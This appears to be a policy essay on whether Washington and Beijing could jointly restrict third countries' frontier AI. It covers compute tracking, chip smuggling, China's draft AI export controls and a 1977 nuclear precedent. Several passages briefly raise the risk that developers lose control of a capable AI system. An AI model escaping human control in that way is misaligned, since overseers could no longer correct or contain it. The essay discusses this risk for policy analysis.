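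Smuggling into China shows how much these records can miss. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. That is almost four-fifths of the number needed for the one-gigawatt site, though the chips went to many buyers. Customs records revealed part of the traffic. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The mismatch gave outsiders a useful warning, but only after many of the goods had been shipped, as happened when Britain discovered Pakistan's inverter orders in the 1970s.

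A country might not need a large site. It could rent computing abroad, and then only the cloud company's records would show who was training what. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's capacity lies outside the top companies, so there is plenty to rent. A country could also train a model on the answers of a better one, which takes far less computing than starting from scratch. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that the Chinese company DeepSeek "almost certainly" did this with Western models. Satellite images and sales records also wouldn't reveal a better training algorithm.

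### Who controls the chips, the cloud and the models

The United States has most of the leverage over AI hardware. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. China's Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch thinks that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

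TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, so neither power owns the most important factories. Taiwan relies on American protection and China claims the island, so TSMC can follow American export rules but would be an awkward partner in a system that Beijing helped to run.

An American embargo would work best against a country that had not yet built its site. Installed chips keep running for years, though a cloud company can cut off a customer at once. A country still building its site would need tens of billions of dollars' worth of hardware, which only American companies and their suppliers can deliver in such quantities. China could not replace that supply, because it does not have enough chips for its own companies.

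China's strength is in models, and its companies publish the weights of many of their best ones. Running a model takes much less hardware than training one, so a country under an American embargo could download a Chinese model and adapt it. It would still lack a frontier programme, but it would have useful AI and a better starting point for later training.

Washington showed in June 2026 that it could also cut off access to American models. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and Dodge and Hochberg report that Anthropic then withdrew two of them, Mythos and Fable, from public release. The department had cancelled the order by 6 July, according to a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's business development centre (2026).

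The episode probably made joint pressure harder. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that other countries will not give up Chinese models when American ones "might vanish overnight". A government could also conclude that it needs its own model. West European customers reached a similar conclusion when Washington stopped signing uranium enrichment contracts in 1974.

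### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government published a draft that would give it some control over the spread of Chinese AI models. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of export bans and restrictions. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26.

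Under the main AI rules that Chan (2026) describes in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents for national defence and critical infrastructure. It could also restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and models with certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters. The rules also cover the design of some AI chips.

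If Beijing used these rules to refuse a licence to a country that Washington had cut off, it would be acting as a second supplier in an embargo, much as Moscow did in the London suppliers' group. The commerce ministry did give preventing misuse as one of its aims, and mentioned software that can write and alter malicious code on its own. But the draft leaves several ways around such an embargo:

- **Online access.** It covers the deployment of controlled models on foreign computers, but a foreign customer could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. These details appear in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).
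- **Published technology.** It exempts anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and it promises simpler licensing for further open-source exports.
- **Smaller models.** Size is a poor guide to ability. Stanford HAI notes that the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

Early practice suggests that Beijing wants to supervise exports more than stop them. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account linked to state television, reported that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad within a week of the draft. The ministry's published explanation of the controls does not mention promises or inspections like those the London guidelines required from buyers.

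Beijing was also thinking about its rivalry with Washington. AsiaOne reported that in July Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. MacCarthy writes that China's leaders feared the United States could use such models to attack Chinese networks. China could one day use controls of this kind in joint action with the United States, but the two governments would first have to agree on which countries to deny access.

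### A danger, a market or an ally

Both governments now treat most third countries as customers. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, describing the American aim as "American models running on American hardware all over the world". Chinese companies sell access to their models in South East Asia and the Middle East, and Beijing is seeking AI partners across the global South.

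This makes China a different partner from the Soviet Union of the 1970s, which sold few reactors and so lost little by favouring strict rules. In AI, both leading powers are more like France and West Germany in that period, and each would worry that the other would take any customer it gave up. American companies also use Chinese models. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

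Commerce would matter less if a third country's AI frightened both governments. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), published by GCSP, a security institute in Geneva, lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control over AI systems as fears they share. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors. Acting together against small groups that neither government protects would be much easier than acting against a state.

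A third country's programme would usually affect the two powers unequally. A frontier model in Japan or Britain would run on American chips and probably strengthen the American side, so Beijing would have more reason than Washington to stop it. Washington would have more reason to stop a Russian model. Patrons made the same calculation in the nuclear cases, and here the patron would also have a commercial reason not to press its partner, because doing so would lose a sale.

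The only shared fear that clearly affects both powers alike is that a third country could lose control of a very capable AI system. The harm could spread to the United States and China, whichever of them was that country's patron. How strongly this fear would motivate them depends on how likely their leaders think such a loss of control is. Despite the two powers' new dialogue on AI, neither Trump nor Xi has publicly called a third country's AI programme a danger to both.

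### August 1977 with an AI site

Suppose Beijing learns that a Gulf state with a one-gigawatt site is about to train a model that both powers would consider dangerous. It warns Washington, as Moscow did about the Kalahari shafts.

| August 1977 | The same step with an AI site | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites photograph the test site | Satellites photograph buildings, chillers and power lines | **Yes**, for a large site |
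| Brezhnev warns Carter | Beijing uses the new channel for AI incidents, or its ambassador | **Yes**, if it will reveal what it knows |
| American photographs confirm the site's purpose within days | Photographs confirm a data centre but not the training plan | **No**, unless a company's records or an informant shows the plan |
| Both governments regard a nuclear test as the line | The two governments have set no limit on training | **No** |
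| The United States and France threaten to end nuclear cooperation | Washington threatens to stop chips, repairs and cloud services | **Yes**, while the country still needs them |
| South Africa has no patron to protect it | The target is an American partner and a large customer | **No** |
| South Africa gives three public assurances | The Gulf state promises not to train the model | **Yes** |
| Satellites keep watching the site | Monitors inside the site would have to check what the chips do | **No**, from outside |

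Washington could avoid the problem of confirmation if an American company ran the site, because the company could look at its customer's work. The lack of an agreed limit is a more serious problem. In 1977 nobody had to explain why a nuclear test mattered, but the Gulf state could say that its model was no more dangerous than those already on sale in California and Hangzhou, and Washington would have no rule to cite in reply.

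There is already a partial basis for such a rule. GCSP reports that South Korea's law, a Chinese technical standard and a draft bill in the US Congress all set their highest tier at or near 10²⁶ operations. However, they use this threshold to decide which models need more scrutiny, not to forbid any.

Washington and Beijing would also have less time. In 1977 seventeen days passed between Brezhnev's message and Carter's announcement. The example site could reach 10²⁷ operations, ten times the level in these laws, in about two weeks. Diplomats would have to act while the country was still building the site or waiting for chips, when the evidence of a dangerous purpose would be weakest.

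If the site were in Russia, Washington would give the warning and Beijing would have to apply the pressure. American companies would have no contracts there to cancel. China could restrict trade, chips and models, but it would be punishing a partner it values as a counterweight to the United States. Washington has asked China for that kind of help against North Korea and Iran, and China has given much less of it since 2022.

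### The case for joint policing

Supporters can point out that governments would have few companies to watch. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay from China Focus, counts about two dozen organisations at the frontier across the United States and China, compared with the 50,000 exporters that American trade controls had to reach in 2019. It proposes that American and Chinese engineers agree on tests for dangerous abilities, and warns that the opportunity will shrink as open-weight models and foreign sales spread. The essay is about American and Chinese companies, but the argument is stronger for third countries, which have even fewer developers able to train a frontier model.

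Hardware is another reason to act early. A newcomer today needs American-designed chips made in Taiwan and a site so large that anyone can photograph it. These constraints could all weaken if Huawei or others catch up in chipmaking, or if better algorithms let small sites do the same work.

The argument is strongest if the United States and China have already limited their own AI. Each would then fear that a third country might overtake both while they held back, so both would gain from policing third countries together. A patron could tell its partner that it was asking for nothing it had not accepted itself, and China would have a reason to refuse customers whom the United States had also refused.

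### The case against

Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control with China altogether. They argue that Beijing would cheat while American courts enforced the rules at home, and that limits would mainly slow the United States, which is ahead. They call meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime", because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They say the real leverage over China is industrial, such as chipmaking tools and advanced packaging, and that Washington should use it.

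They overstate the difficulty of inspection by listing computing and electricity as things nobody can inspect. Epoch's work shows that outsiders can estimate both at large sites from public sources. Their argument is stronger on how computing is used, which was also where the 1977 replay failed. Their argument about cheating is weaker when the target is a third country, since Beijing would not be promising to limit itself. But Beijing could still cheat as a supplier, by letting its companies sell quietly to a country that Washington had cut off.

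Some opponents would object that the two powers would be policing the wrong countries. The United States and China together have about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute and train nearly all frontier models, so most of the danger from such models comes from their own companies. Dodge and Hochberg's own examples support this, because no restriction on France or the UAE would have prevented them. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets.

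The superpowers also held most of the world's nuclear weapons when they wrote the NPT, and the treaty was still useful, because each new nuclear state could start a war that the others did not want. A new AI power might likewise add risk if it was careless or failed to protect its model from theft. But a nuclear arsenal is dangerous mainly if someone uses it, whereas a developer could lose control of an AI system by accident. The United States and China have the largest and least familiar of these systems.

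Third countries would raise this objection. India refused to sign the NPT, and GCSP observes that India and many developing countries judge AI rules by who gets access to frontier models. They could add that some possible targets have stricter AI laws than the United States, which would be helping to police them. South Korea has an AI law that covers the most powerful models, while President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks American developers to voluntarily give the government up to thirty days' access before release and rejects mandatory licensing.
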